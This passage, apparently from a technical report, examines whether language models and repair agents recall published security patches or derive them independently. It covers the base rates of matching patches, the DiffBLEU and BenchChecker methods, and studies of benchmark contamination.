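There is more to decide when the user's input is not a value. A placeholder cannot stand for the name of a table or column, so it doesn't help if users choose which column to sort by. For these cases OWASP recommends redesigning the query or accepting only names from a fixed list:

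```java
String column = switch (sort) {
    case "name" -> "user_name";
    case "date" -> "created_at";
    default -> throw new IllegalArgumentException("unknown sort order");
};
```

The names in the list have to match real columns, so engineers would largely agree on them. But the standard remedy again doesn't determine how to handle unknown input. This version raises an error, while another engineer might sort by name.

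The age of a patch also matters because standard remedies change. Some developers used to fix injection flaws by escaping, which means marking special characters such as quotation marks so that the database reads them as text. OWASP now strongly discourages this. If a model escapes the input by hand, as the developer patch did, it has departed from the advice it is most likely to have learned, so the match is stronger evidence of recall than a matching parameterized query would be.

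These conclusions come from published guidance and from how databases work, because counts of real patches provide little evidence about injection. Only about 30 of the patches that Liu and colleagues collected (0.8%) mainly keep input separate from instructions, and all of them are in C or C++.

### Use-after-free

The standard remedy determines the least about patches for use-after-free. Li and colleagues also inspected 167 repairs of this flaw, and the most common edit, adding a function call, accounted for only 27 of them. Most of the added calls served one of two strategies.

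Some patches add a lock, which makes one part of the program wait while another uses the object. Others add a reference count, a number stored with the object that records how many parts of the program are using it. The program frees the object when the count reaches zero. Suppose one thread, a part of the program that runs alongside others, closes a connection while another is still reading from it. Either strategy could fix this:

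```c
/* with a lock; the code that frees conn takes the same lock */
mutex_lock(&conn_lock);
if (conn_is_open(id))
    read_from(id);
mutex_unlock(&conn_lock);

/* with a reference count */
conn = get_conn(id);      /* adds one to the count */
if (conn) {
    read_from(conn);
    put_conn(conn);       /* subtracts one, frees at zero */
}
```

The surrounding program often favors one fix over another. If connections already have a reference count, most engineers would use it. If reading can take several seconds, a lock would hold up every other thread waiting for that lock. In a program with neither mechanism, two competent engineers could easily choose differently. The loop that releases a linked list needs neither a reference count nor a lock, only a change in the order of its operations.

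The location of a lock or reference count fix is also harder to predict. A length check is usually one statement, but a lock has to cover both the code that uses the object and the code that frees it, which may be in different files. Each reference count increase needs a matching decrease on every path out of the function, including error paths.

Patches for the same general problem can make opposite edits. Liu and colleagues found two Linux patches that both correct how the code releases resources. In a Wi-Fi driver, three error exits left a buffer allocated, so the patch frees the buffer before each return. In the code that opens files, a function had already cleaned up after an error, so the patch skips a second cleanup that had been linked to a use-after-free. A programmer who knew only that the bug involved releasing resources could not tell whether to add a release or skip one.

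### How far templates go

Some repair tools make most of the four choices in advance, which gives a rough measure of how hard the remaining ones are. *Fixing 7,400 Bugs for 1$* (Zheng, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes WILLIAMT, a tool with two main templates. The one for bounds errors ends the program if an address lies outside its buffer, and the one for use-after-free ends it if the program has already freed the memory. WILLIAMT reads the error type and the crashing line from the sanitizer's report and inserts the check one line above, so the language model only has to name the variables.

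WILLIAMT stopped the reported crash for 46.1% of 358 memory errors with GPT-4o, and for 38.0% with Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. The modest gap suggests that naming the right variables takes little ability when the tool has already made the other choices.

Many of the problems came from choices that the standard remedy leaves open. WILLIAMT produced no usable patch for about 37% of the errors, often because a line inserted just above the crash broke the surrounding code. The researchers examined the 165 working patches generated with GPT-4o. Only 56 let the program run normally up to the faulty access, both on the PoC and, as far as a manual review could tell, on other inputs. The rest stopped the program too early or might block valid input. Even those 56 patches shut the program down. That is acceptable for a stopgap, which is the tool's stated purpose, but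 not for a permanent repair to a server.

Hu and colleagues argue that templates generally fail even within a single type of flaw. Their example is CVE-2017-13710, a null-pointer error in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. They compare a template from VFix, a repair tool for Java, with the developers' patch. In shortened C, the two are:

```c
/* the template */
if (obj == NULL) return;

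/* the developer patch */
if (idx == NULL || shdr->sh_size < 4) {
    /* See PR 21957 for a reproducer. */
    _bfd_error_handler("group section '%A' has no contents" /* ... */);
    elf_tdata(abfd)->group_sect_ptr[i] = NULL;
    bfd_set_error(bfd_error_bad_value);
    return FALSE;
}
```

The template puts a null check in the right place but only returns early. The developers' patch also sets an entry in `group_sect_ptr`, a list of sections in the file, to NULL. Hu and colleagues call this step a resource release and say that the flaw remains without it. They appear to be right about the template, since returning early leaves the bad entry in the list.

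The example is weaker as evidence about people or language models, because they can read the rest of the program. An engineer who followed the list to its other uses could see why the entry must be removed, though someone who only copied the null check from a tutorial would miss it. So the case shows that a good repair can need more than the standard fix, but not that the extra step is unpredictable.

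Li and colleagues' results fit this reading. They trained a small model on 3,789 past patches to predict the type of edit and the specific check or call from the vulnerable function and the type of flaw. On 100 test cases, its first guess had the right type of edit 43% of the time and the right check or call 19%. With ten guesses, the figures rose to 80% and 58%. A stronger model would probably do better on both, but the type of edit was clearly easier to predict than the specific check or call.

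In a sample of 100 failed VulKey repairs, the tool lacked definitions from outside the function in 35 and misused or failed to recognize the project's own functions in 24. An agent that can open every file could find much of that information. Another 10 failed because the fix needed an exact string or constant, which may not appear anywhere else in the project.

### What two engineers would share

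Two engineers who diagnose a bounds error the same way would probably write checks that compare the same quantities, somewhere between where the program obtains the length and where it uses it. They would repair a simple database query almost identically. For a use-after-free, they would agree that the object has to outlive its last use, but perhaps not on how to ensure that.

Engineers can write the same check in different ways. One might return early when a copy is too long, and another might put the copy inside an `if` statement so that it runs only when the length is safe. Liu and colleagues count both as the same fix pattern.

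In one case from their repair experiment, an idiom from other projects led a model to the developers' own solution. A Linux network driver filled in two fields of a data structure and then copied all of it to the user, including 16 bytes that might hold leftover data. Given randomly chosen examples of other fixes, GLM-4.5-Air added a pointer check and did not fix the leak. With relevant examples, including one from the remote-desktop library LibVNCServer, it cleared the whole structure first, as the developers had done. It still did so when the researchers excluded examples from Linux and related projects.

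GLM may have seen the Linux patch in training, but it did not produce the fix until it had the right examples. However, the researchers had used the developers' patch to find those examples, so the choice of examples carried information about the fix.

A detail can serve as a fingerprint of one source only if an engineer could not easily get it elsewhere. The binutils patch contains both kinds of detail:

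| Part of the patch | Where else an engineer could get it |
|---|---|
| `idx == NULL` | The standard null check |
| `shdr->sh_size < 4` | Later code in the function, which divides the size by 4 |
| Setting the list entry to NULL | The code that uses the list |
| `return FALSE` and the error code | The library's conventions for reporting errors |
| The wording of the error message | Nowhere, at least not word for word |
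| The comment about PR 21957 | The project's bug tracker |

Only the last two rows point to this particular patch. The bug number is the stronger clue, because someone else could write a short message about an empty section in nearly the same words. But the bug number isn't a clue if the researchers gave the model the bug report.

A numeric limit, too, is a fingerprint only if it appears nowhere in the project's code, its documentation or the standards it follows. The number 4093 could meet that condition, but 16 does not if another file declares an array of that size.

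Edits that the repair does not need can also identify a source. The developers who fixed CVE-2017-9043, another binutils flaw, rejected any number longer than the variable meant to hold it and gave that variable a wider type. VulnFix, an automated repair tool, produced a check with the same limit of 8 bytes but did not change the type. Hu and colleagues treat the two patches as equivalent, although the developers' version prints an error and returns, while VulnFix's ends the program. A patch that repeated the developers' error message and type change would be much harder to explain by the flaw alone.

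Datasets often lose the incidental details that could suggest a model recalled a patch. When Li and colleagues extracted repair patterns, they told GPT-4.1 to avoid logging, comments and temporary variables, which are noise when the goal is a general idiom. Shen and colleagues cleaned their developer patches, so comparing a model's patch with theirs could miss an unrelated edit that the model reproduced. Researchers looking for such details need the original commit.

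A model that writes "PR 21957" without having seen the bug report has almost certainly drawn on the project's own text. But a fingerprint like this does not show whether the model learned that text in training or found it during the task, as an agent with web access could.

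## Why matching the developer's patch does not prove recall

Few patches contain a giveaway like "PR 21957". More often, the evidence for recall is just that the model wrote the same code as the developers, or nearly the same. The argument goes like this:

1. The model's patch matches the published one.
2. Without recall, the model would probably have written something else.
3. So the model recalled the patch.

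Researchers can easily check for a match once they have decided whether to count similar code or only identical text. Whether a match indicates recall depends on the base rate of matching, which is how often a model that never saw the developer's patch would write the same one. Comparing the two patches cannot reveal that rate. It is close to zero for the 4093 patch, so a match there indicates recall, but it is high for the null check, so even an exact match does not.

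### Recall as a hypothesis test

Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, wrote prompts meant to make models repeat what they had seen in training, then compared the repairs with the developers' own. Over 78% of the corrected bugs had a repair identical to the developers'. Two months later Kong and Xie, this time with Shangqing Liu, published a fuller study that sets out the reasoning behind such comparisons. It treats the detection of memorized patches as a hypothesis test:

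1. Start from the null hypothesis that the model did not memorize the patch.
2. Choose an event that would be very unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.
3. Run the model and see whether the event happens.
4. If it does, reject the null hypothesis and count the patch as potentially memorized.

Kong, Xie and Liu argue that all existing detection methods fit this scheme and differ only in the event they use. The researchers use two events themselves. In the first, the model's patch exactly matches the developer's. In the second, the model still writes the old fix after the buggy code has been heavily changed.

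The tests used two collections of Java bugs. Defects4J is old, popular and probably in the training data, while GitBug-Java is newer and probably not. On Defects4J, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches and 87.42% of CodeLlama-7b's were identical to the developers'. Both models are several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models.

The scheme works only if the chosen event is unlikely without memorization. Kong, Xie and Liu argued that earlier detection methods may not meet this requirement. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random memorized item above a random item that is not memorized. Most scored below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing.

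An exact match does not prove recall either. *Towards Generating Functionally Correct Code Edits* describes a Java bug in which a programmer had passed the arguments to `containsMatch` in the wrong positions. The developers fixed it by moving the arguments to the right positions. Most programmers who noticed the mistake would write exactly the same line.

The match rate also depends on whether researchers divide by all bugs or only by correct patches. Kong, Xie and Liu counted matches among correct patches only, and simple bugs can be correctly fixed in only a few ways. Suppose a model that never saw the fixes repairs 40 bugs out of 100 and writes the developers' exact patch for 25 of them. It matches on 25% of the bugs but on 62.5% of its correct patches.

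*Towards Generating Functionally Correct Code Edits from Natural Language Issue Descriptions* (2023) shows how much the match rate can depend on whether it is counted by patch or by bug. The researchers sampled many patches for each bug and kept those that passed the tests. Only 3% of the passing patches from gpt-3.5-turbo and 8.5% of those from code-davinci-edit-001 were identical to the developers'. Counted by bug, code-davinci-edit-001 produced an identical patch for 32 of the 151 bugs it fixed, or 21%. Sampling more patches gives a model more chances to match. If each attempt had a 5% chance, ten independent attempts would produce at least one match 40% of the time.

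### The base rate in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the probability of recall after a match:

```
P(recall | match) = r × m / (r × m + (1 − r) × b)
```

Here r is the chance that the model recalls the patch, estimated before seeing its output, m is the chance of a match if it does recall the patch, and b is the base rate of matching. The formula assumes that a model that doesn't recall the patch matches it at the base rate.

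The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let r be 0.3 and m be 0.9. Among 1,000 flaws, the model then recalls the patch for 300 and matches it on 270 of those. How many of the other 700 also match depends on the kind of patch:

| Patch | Base rate | Matches without recall | Probability of recall after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check with an arbitrary constant | 0.01 | 7 | 0.97 |
| A check with several plausible limits | 0.1 | 70 | 0.79 |
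| A one-line null check | 0.6 | 420 | 0.39 |

A match on the arbitrary constant raises the probability of recall from 0.3 to 0.97, while a match on the null check raises it only to 0.39. From the same starting point, a match would make recall at least 95% likely only if the base rate, meaning the chance of matching without recall, were about 2% or lower.

The probability of recall also depends on the starting estimate, r. If r is 0.05 instead of 0.3, the probability is 0.83 for the arbitrary constant and 0.07 for the null check. The hypothesis test does not use r. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis whenever a 1-in-100 event occurs might expect to be wrong one time in a hundred, but when r is 0.05, about one in six of the patches flagged this way would not be recalled.

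A patch that differs from the developer's may still be recalled, because a model can rewrite a patch it remembers. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues decided against using matching to test for contamination. They expect the problem to be worse with agents, whose long sessions of editing and testing can reshape the final patch.

### Estimating the base rate

A copy of the model trained without the patch would directly show how often it produces a matching patch without having seen the original, but outsiders have no such copy of a commercial model. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the same point about tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They argue that nobody can say how often such a test would give a positive result for a model that had not seen the text.

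A common way to estimate how often a memorization test gives false alarms is to run it on texts published after the training cutoff, as Cooper and colleagues did. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that these newer texts may differ from the text being tested. In their example, a text looks memorized half the time even in models that never trained on it, while the comparison texts never do. The comparison would suggest a false alarm rate of zero, when the rate for this text is one in two. The same mistake is easy to make with patches. Use-after-free repairs vary much more than null checks, so a false alarm rate estimated from recent use-after-free repairs would be far too low for a null check.

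New bugs with known fixes give a rough idea of how often small repairs match the reference patch without recall. In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) created simple one-file bugs that follow the patterns of Defects4J bugs and gave them to two repair systems running six models. Depending on the system and model, the patches passed the tests for 72% to 94% of the bugs and exactly matched the reference for 17.5% to 33.6%. An exact match should also pass, so about 19% to 46% of the passing patches were identical to the reference.

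No model could have memorized these fixes, though a model that had memorized the original bug's fix could have adapted it. Ma and colleagues also planted bugs with the same root causes in 28 real projects. In those projects, exact matches fell to between 0% and 10.6% of the bugs, but the systems fixed at most 23% of them.

For small Java bugs, a base rate of one in five or higher is realistic, which is still well below the 79% and 87% that Kong, Xie and Liu found on Defects4J. Recall may explain some of the gap, but the bugs and most of the models were different. Ma and colleagues also counted every patch that passed the tests, including any that were wrong in ways the tests missed, which lowers the share of matches.

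The more information a model receives about a bug, the more likely it is to match the developers' patch without recalling it. Wu and colleagues looked at 61 bugs that leading repair agents consistently fixed although the developers' patch was probably not in the training data. For 21 of them, the bug report hinted at the solution. One report suggested raising a `ValueError`, which is what the developers' patch does. The sanitizer report in a security repair test also narrows the choice of patch.

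### Similar patches on SEC-bench

Shen and colleagues applied the argument from a match to security flaws. Before building PATCHBENCH, they studied SEC-bench, the existing benchmark behind Codex's 97.3% pass rate. Exact matching would have missed cases like the OpenEXR repair, where Codex wrote the developers' check with a different error message. They therefore created a similarity score, DiffBLEU, by adapting an older measure of code similarity called CodeBLEU:

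```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc)      + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)
```

Δr is the developer patch and Δc is the model's patch. Cr and Cc are the pieces of code around each patch that affect it or depend on it. The four parts measure different kinds of overlap:

- BLEU measures how many short sequences of tokens in the model's patch also appear in the developers'.
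- BLEUw does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `return`.
- Match_ast is the share of the model's syntax structures that also appear in the developers' version.
- Match_df is the share of data-flow links, which connect the place where code sets a variable to the places that use it, that appear in both.

Before comparing two patches, the program separates added lines from removed ones, so that adding a check does not look like deleting it. It also removes comments and replaces literals, the fixed values written into code, with placeholders. These changes make the two OpenEXR patches look alike, as intended. But they also make `if (len > 4093) return -1;` identical to `if (len > 22) return -1;` and remove comments such as "See PR 21957". DiffBLEU therefore leaves out many of the details that would best distinguish recall from an ordinary repair.

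The surrounding code also has a large effect on the score. The two text scores contribute at most 0.6, so a patch cannot reach 0.75, the threshold that Shen and colleagues chose, by wording alone. But two patches that make the same kind of edit in the same place share most of their surroundings, because that code was already in the project. If both context scores were 0.95, the text scores would need to average only 0.62, which a standard length check in the obvious place could reach.

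Shen and colleagues used human judgments to set the threshold. They had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for 100 tasks from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. Three security researchers independently judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers', considering control flow, the use of variables and statements, and error handling, and the majority decided. The team then repeated the exercise on another 100 tasks to check the threshold. At 0.75, DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the majority had judged dissimilar, and 1.1% of the patches it did not flag had been judged similar.

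The check covered only 100 patches. A rate of 1.1% means one missed patch among roughly 90, so DiffBLEU flagged only about ten. More importantly, the researchers labeled similarity, not recall. If two programmers independently wrote the same null check, their patches would correctly be labeled "similar". The calibration therefore supports using DiffBLEU to measure whether two patches resemble each other, but not to determine why they do.

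In the main study, Shen and colleagues tested three models in two settings. In the local setting, a model received the function or structure that the developers had changed, along with macros from the header files, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the agent setting, the same model had the whole repository, the sanitizer report, the PoC and the commands to build and test the program. These are the shares of patches that scored above 0.75:

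| Model and agent | Local code only | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues call the patches above the threshold memorized. They suggest that agents score higher because the extra code context helps the underlying model reproduce more of what it memorized. That is plausible, since Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts extracted more memorized text.

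But extra context would also bring a model that works out the fix itself closer to the developers' patch. An agent can find the macro that the project uses for bounds checks, the field that stores a record's true length, and the way neighboring functions report errors. It can also discard a patch that does not compile or does not stop the crash, while a model in the local setting has to submit its first attempt. Locating the flaw does not explain the difference, because the local models already had the code that the developers changed. Agents would match more often under either explanation, so the rise from 11% to 25% does not distinguish between them.

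The 25% is also compatible with a wide range of recall rates. If s is the share of patches that match, then

```
s = r × m + (1 − r) × b     so     r = (s − b) / (m − b)
```

where r is now the share of patches that the model recalled. Using the observed 25% and again assuming that a recalled patch matches 90% of the time, different base rates give very different results:

| Assumed base rate | Share of all patches recalled | Share of matching patches recalled |
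|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 97% |
| 10% | 19% | 68% |
| 20% | 7% | 26% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The study doesn't estimate the base rate. More than half of the C and C++ security patches that Liu and colleagues sorted add a condition that rejects an operation, an edit that programmers could easily arrive at independently. So the higher base rates in the table can't be dismissed. Measuring the rate would require running the same agents on flaws fixed after their training cutoff and scoring the results with DiffBLEU.

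Shen and colleagues call memorization "a real threat" to these evaluations in their abstract, but they are more cautious in their discussion. They write that the training data of commercial models is not public and that their study is not meant to identify exactly what a model memorized. They present it as a warning that models can train on old patches and produce very similar ones without working out the root cause. Their figures justify that warning, since a benchmark of public flaws can't rule out recall for the quarter of agent patches that look like the developers', but the figures don't show that agents recalled those patches. On PATCHBENCH, which moves flaws into altered code, the flagged share was close to zero, but the flaws there are also harder to locate.

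### Matches that are hard to explain otherwise

Some matches would be so unlikely without recall that recall is the only reasonable explanation. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Mamede and colleagues (2024) found that an older model, codegen-multi, reproduced a repaired Defects4J file token by token, including the comments. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 showed limited signs of memorization.

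Evidence of this kind persuaded OpenAI to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. All three reproduced patches or details of the task descriptions for at least some tasks.

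How strongly a matching patch suggests recall depends on what the model was given. Gemini received only a task's identifier, `django__django-11099`, and a request for the task's text and patch. It returned both edits in the patch, with the correct line numbers. Each edit changes `$` to `\Z` at the end of a pattern for valid usernames, the usual way in Python to stop the pattern from accepting a trailing newline. A programmer who had read the bug report could easily have written the same fix, but Gemini had no bug report or code, so it was very unlikely to guess the patch. In a normal repair test, which provides both, the same edits would be weak evidence of recall.

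GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote the developers' new condition exactly:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

OpenAI describes this as the exact patch, but the hint supplies half of the condition, and a model that knows Django could probably name the function. GPT-5.2 also put the check at the start of the function, while the developers put it after a line that looks for the username under another name. A site that identifies users by email address could therefore reject valid logins, because GPT-5.2's version would return before it looked for the address. The second half of the condition suggests recall, but much less strongly than Gemini's answer does.

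Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. The comment is too specific to guess, but the patch deletes it, so it was already in the file before the fix. The prompt had also mentioned the behavior that the patch removed. The quotation proves that Claude remembered the old code, which a repair test would have given it anyway, but not that it remembered the repair.

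All three models were answering questions designed to bring out memories, which they might not use when fixing a bug. One of OpenAI's observations comes from ordinary repair work, on a Django task whose hidden tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not specifically ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. It was using knowledge of the real project, but that knowledge could have come from Django's release notes rather than the patch.

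Zhang, Das and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that do support a firm conclusion about training data: detailed reproduction of long passages, watermarks that an owner hides in a text before publishing it, and random strings called canaries. With canaries, the calculation is simple. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. A researcher scores every possible number by how likely the model finds it and notes where the real one ranks. If the model never saw the number, then

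```
P(the real number ranks in the top k) ≤ k / N
```

where N is the number of possibilities. With a billion possible numbers, an unexposed model would put the real one first at most once in a billion times. The bound holds without retraining because the site chose the number at random.

Security patches rarely meet these conditions. Many are too short to count as long passages, and developers do not choose limits at random. Even 4093 is a little less surprising than most four-digit numbers, because it is just below 4096, a common buffer size. If the developers had drawn the limit at random from 1,000 candidates, a model that had never seen the patch would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first. Without a random draw, the researcher has to judge how surprising the number is.

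Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how much a test for training data depends on asking about unusual details. They test whether a model trained on a repository by asking it to complete lines of the project's code, normally asking only for words that appear in few other repositories. On one benchmark with known training data, this test wrongly flagged none of the repositories the model had not seen, but it flagged 48.6% of them when Wu and colleagues also allowed common words. Even with rare words, the allowance for lucky guesses that worked best was about 8% per question in Python and 20% in Java, a difference they attribute to Java's more regular structure.

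### Comparing groups of tasks

Researchers may be able to measure recall across many patches even when they cannot tell whether a model recalled a particular one. Suppose a model matches the developers' patch on 40 of 100 flaws whose fixes were in its training data, and on 30 of 100 comparable flaws whose fixes were not. Then exposure to the fixes in training explains about 10 of the 40 matches.

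Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether a model trained on an item often flag unseen items that closely resemble its training data. They conclude that these tests can identify a group of similar items that the model memorized, but cannot reliably pick out which of them it trained on. The tests would have the same problem with a family of near-identical null checks.

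Wu and colleagues divided the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by whether the developers' patch was still in the project's code at a model's training cutoff. The ten leading entries solved a smaller share of the tasks whose patch was gone than of the whole benchmark. The relative drop was more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, and mostly under 10% on easier tasks.

The hard group had only 42 tasks, though. The top entry solved 10 of the 17 with a surviving patch and 9 of the other 25, a gap that could be chance for a single entry. All ten entries showed the drop, but they worked on the same tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The tasks with and without surviving patches may also differ in other ways. Most of the patches predate the models' training cutoffs, so when a patch did not survive, it was usually because developers had since rewritten it, and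 code that developers keep rewriting may be harder to repair.

Across the benchmark, the drop shrank from 42.5% for the best entries of 2023 to 5.2% for those of 2025. Wu and colleagues interpret this as better generalization in newer models.

Other group comparisons gave mixed results. *Model See Model Do* (2026) sorted bugs by whether the training data held the buggy version, the fixed version, both or neither. Models reproduced buggy lines far more often than fixes, and training on the fix improved their results only marginally. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found a stronger effect. Rewriting the benchmark code lowered the models' success rate, and the size of the drop was related to how familiar the original code was to the model.

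These comparisons used general bug-fixing tasks. A fair comparison for security flaws would match the groups by type of repair, comparing null checks with null checks and reference counts with reference counts. It would also need to establish which patches a model had probably seen.

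## Checking whether the patch was in the training data

Comparing groups of flaws works only if researchers know which patches a model has probably seen. They can often investigate this without looking at the model's repairs, by searching a public training set, measuring how familiar some code is to the model, or working from dates and project histories. A model that has seen a patch may or may not have recalled it when writing its own.

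### Likelihood and n-gram measures

A model usually predicts a file it trained on better than it predicts new code. The standard measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), the model's average surprise per token:

```
NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it)
```

T is the number of tokens, and an NLL of 0 means the model assigned every token a probability of 1. A related measure, n-gram accuracy, measures whether the model, given the text up to some point, writes the next few tokens exactly.

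Ramos and colleagues, who found that codegen-multi reproduced a repaired Defects4J file, measured NLL and five-token accuracy on the fixed files from five bug benchmarks and on files from 2024 GitHub repositories. Codegen-multi's NLL was 5.63 times lower on Defects4J than on the new Java files, and it predicted 82% of Defects4J's five-token sequences exactly. But the models they tested averaged 47% on the new Java files, so nearly half of such sequences are predictable from general coding habits. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on far more data, showed only slightly stronger signs of memorization on Defects4J than on a newer Java benchmark.

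A benchmark's release date turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model had seen its fixes in training. SWE-bench Lite was released after codegen-multi, yet the model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the benchmark was unusually low, because the projects already existed and some of the fixes date from 2017.

These measures score whole files, while a patch may change one word. Wu and colleagues, who built BenchChecker, tested four likelihood-based methods on individual patches and found an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than guessing. One of the patches, in Astropy, changes a `1` at the end of a line to `right`, and the methods gave the line nearly the same score before and after the change. They did much better at detecting whether a project was in the training data, with an AUROC often above 0.8. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial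 models.

### How BenchChecker infers exposure

BenchChecker needs only a model's text output, its training cutoff and the public history of the project. It first checks whether the training data included the repository, and then whether the patch was still in the repository at the cutoff.

For the first step, it looks for snippets that recur in the project, removes a word, and has the model continue from the text before the gap. The model scores a hit if any of its many answers contains the exact word. A good question has to meet three conditions:

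- The snippet is repeated within the project, because models memorize repeated text more reliably. Without this condition, the test recognized only 43% of the repositories it should have, compared with all of them in the full version.
- The missing word is rare in other projects. BenchChecker looks it up in a large sample of public code.
- The word is hard to guess from the context. A small language model estimates how surprising the word is, ignoring any part of it that already appears in the question. Without this condition, the test wrongly flagged 32% of unseen repositories.

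Wu and colleagues give the pointer null check as an example of code to exclude. Any model that knows C will complete `if (ctx ==` with `NULL`, so a correct completion is not evidence that the model trained on the project. BenchChecker leaves out all questions with such a high base rate of correct answers. Its questions can therefore show that a model trained on a project, but not that it remembers a common fix from that project.

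The test then calculates how likely the hits would be by luck. If an unseen project gives a hit with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n questions is

```
p = Σ (from i = k to n)  C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i)
```

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 20 questions and the 8% luck rate that worked best for Python, a model that never saw the project would average 1.6 hits and would reach six or more about four times in a thousand. BenchChecker also gives more weight to rarer and more surprising words. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is only roughly true of snippets from one project, so the tool discards near-duplicates.

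In the second step, which doesn't involve the model, BenchChecker takes the last version of the project from before the cutoff, finds the function that the patch changed, and scores how similar each block of the patch is to the corresponding code. If the similarity is too low to decide, it puts the code from that later version into the old buggy program and runs the tests. If they pass, the project still contained an equivalent fix. Finding the right function first is important for common code. When Wu and colleagues compared a patch's lines with the whole file instead, false alarms rose from 10% to 29% because the same lines happened to appear elsewhere.

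BenchChecker's evaluation used three open models trained on The Stack v2, a public code collection that ends in September 2023, so the true answer for each patch could be looked up. Between 62% and 79% of the patches in six benchmarks were in the collection, and BenchChecker's AUC was around 0.9. It did much better than the likelihood methods, mostly because it uses the project's history while they use only the model's probabilities. The result shows that project histories are a good guide to what a model was trained on, but it does not show what the model retained.

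BenchChecker mostly misses patches that were no longer in the project by the cutoff but remained in old copies elsewhere. These made up about 3% of the Python patches and 10% of the Java ones. It also misses fixes that developers moved. For example, the developers of Jackson, a Java data library, moved a check against creating objects of unsafe types to a separate class, where the comparison did not find it.

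All six benchmarks cover general bugs in Python and Java, not security flaws. BenchChecker also does not check for exposure through text without comparable code, such as bug reports and discussions. This gap probably matters more for security, where advisories and write-ups often explain the fix. For training sets that include full commit histories, Wu and colleagues recommend dropping every task from any project that the first step detects.

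### How exposure changes a score

BenchChecker's first step detected every SWE-bench Verified project in the training data of every commercial model Wu and colleagues analyzed, so the split between seen and unseen patches depended only on cutoff dates and project histories.

The drop in scores after removing the seen tasks shrank between 2023 and 2025, but it is a relative drop, and the best entries' success rates rose from 22% to 79% over the same period. Their counts allow a direct comparison between the two groups of tasks:

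| Model and release date | Solved, patch survived to cutoff | Solved, patch gone by cutoff | Gap in percentage points | Reported relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 95 of 368 (25.8%) | 17 of 132 (12.9%) | 12.9 | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 193 of 371 (52.0%) | 43 of 129 (33.3%) | 18.7 | 29.4% |
| o3, April 2025 | 258 of 359 (71.9%) | 83 of 141 (58.9%) | 13.0 | 13.7% |
| Doubao-Seed, May 2025 | 264 of 326 (81.0%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) | 6.3 | 5.2% |
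| GPT-5, August 2025 | 263 of 351 (74.9%) | 96 of 149 (64.4%) | 10.5 | 10.3% |

In percentage points, o3's gap was as large as GPT-4's, and only Doubao-Seed's was less than half as large. If recall helps only on tasks that a model would otherwise fail, the relevant measure is the share of those failures that exposure turns into successes. This share was higher for the newer models, at about 25% for Doubao-Seed and 30% for GPT-5, compared with about 15% for GPT-4. The falling relative drop is therefore weak evidence that newer models rely less on recall. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

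The two groups also differ in difficulty. Tasks that take a person one to four hours made up 14% of Doubao-Seed's unseen group and 5% of its seen group. If the model had solved the unseen tasks at the rates it achieved on seen tasks of the same difficulty, it would have solved 78.3% of them. Difficulty accounts for 2.7 points of the 6.3-point gap. The rest is about six tasks, which could easily be chance.

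### Buggy and fixed code in the training data

*Model See Model Do* sorted 16,899 one-statement Java bugs by exposure, using a compressed index of The Stack v2 to look up the buggy and fixed versions of each. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the bugs, both for 13%, only the fixed version for 14%, and only the buggy version for 7%. The buggy versions that appeared alone had stayed in their projects far longer than average before someone fixed them.

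They then gave small open models the code before each statement and had them write the next lines five times. The marginal gain from training on only the fix appeared in StarCoder2 and hardly at all in SmolLM3, while training on only the bug clearly made the models write the bug more often. This was a completion task, and the prompts didn't mention a flaw, so the result shows how weakly a single exposure affects ordinary code writing. A repair agent, which is told there is a flaw and roughly where, might make more use of the same memory.

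The effect of exposure depended on the kind of edit. The researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the buggy and fixed versions. For changes of operator, such as `>` to `>=`, every model preferred the fix whichever version it had seen in training. For changed numbers, exposure mattered. By one measure, which compares the least probable token in each version, Mellum-4B preferred the fix in 27 of 35 cases when it had seen only the fix, but in 11 of 21 when it had seen only the bug. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the difference between the null check and the 4093 patch, since general knowledge of code favors the right operator but often can't supply the right number.

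### Security flaws before and after the cutoff

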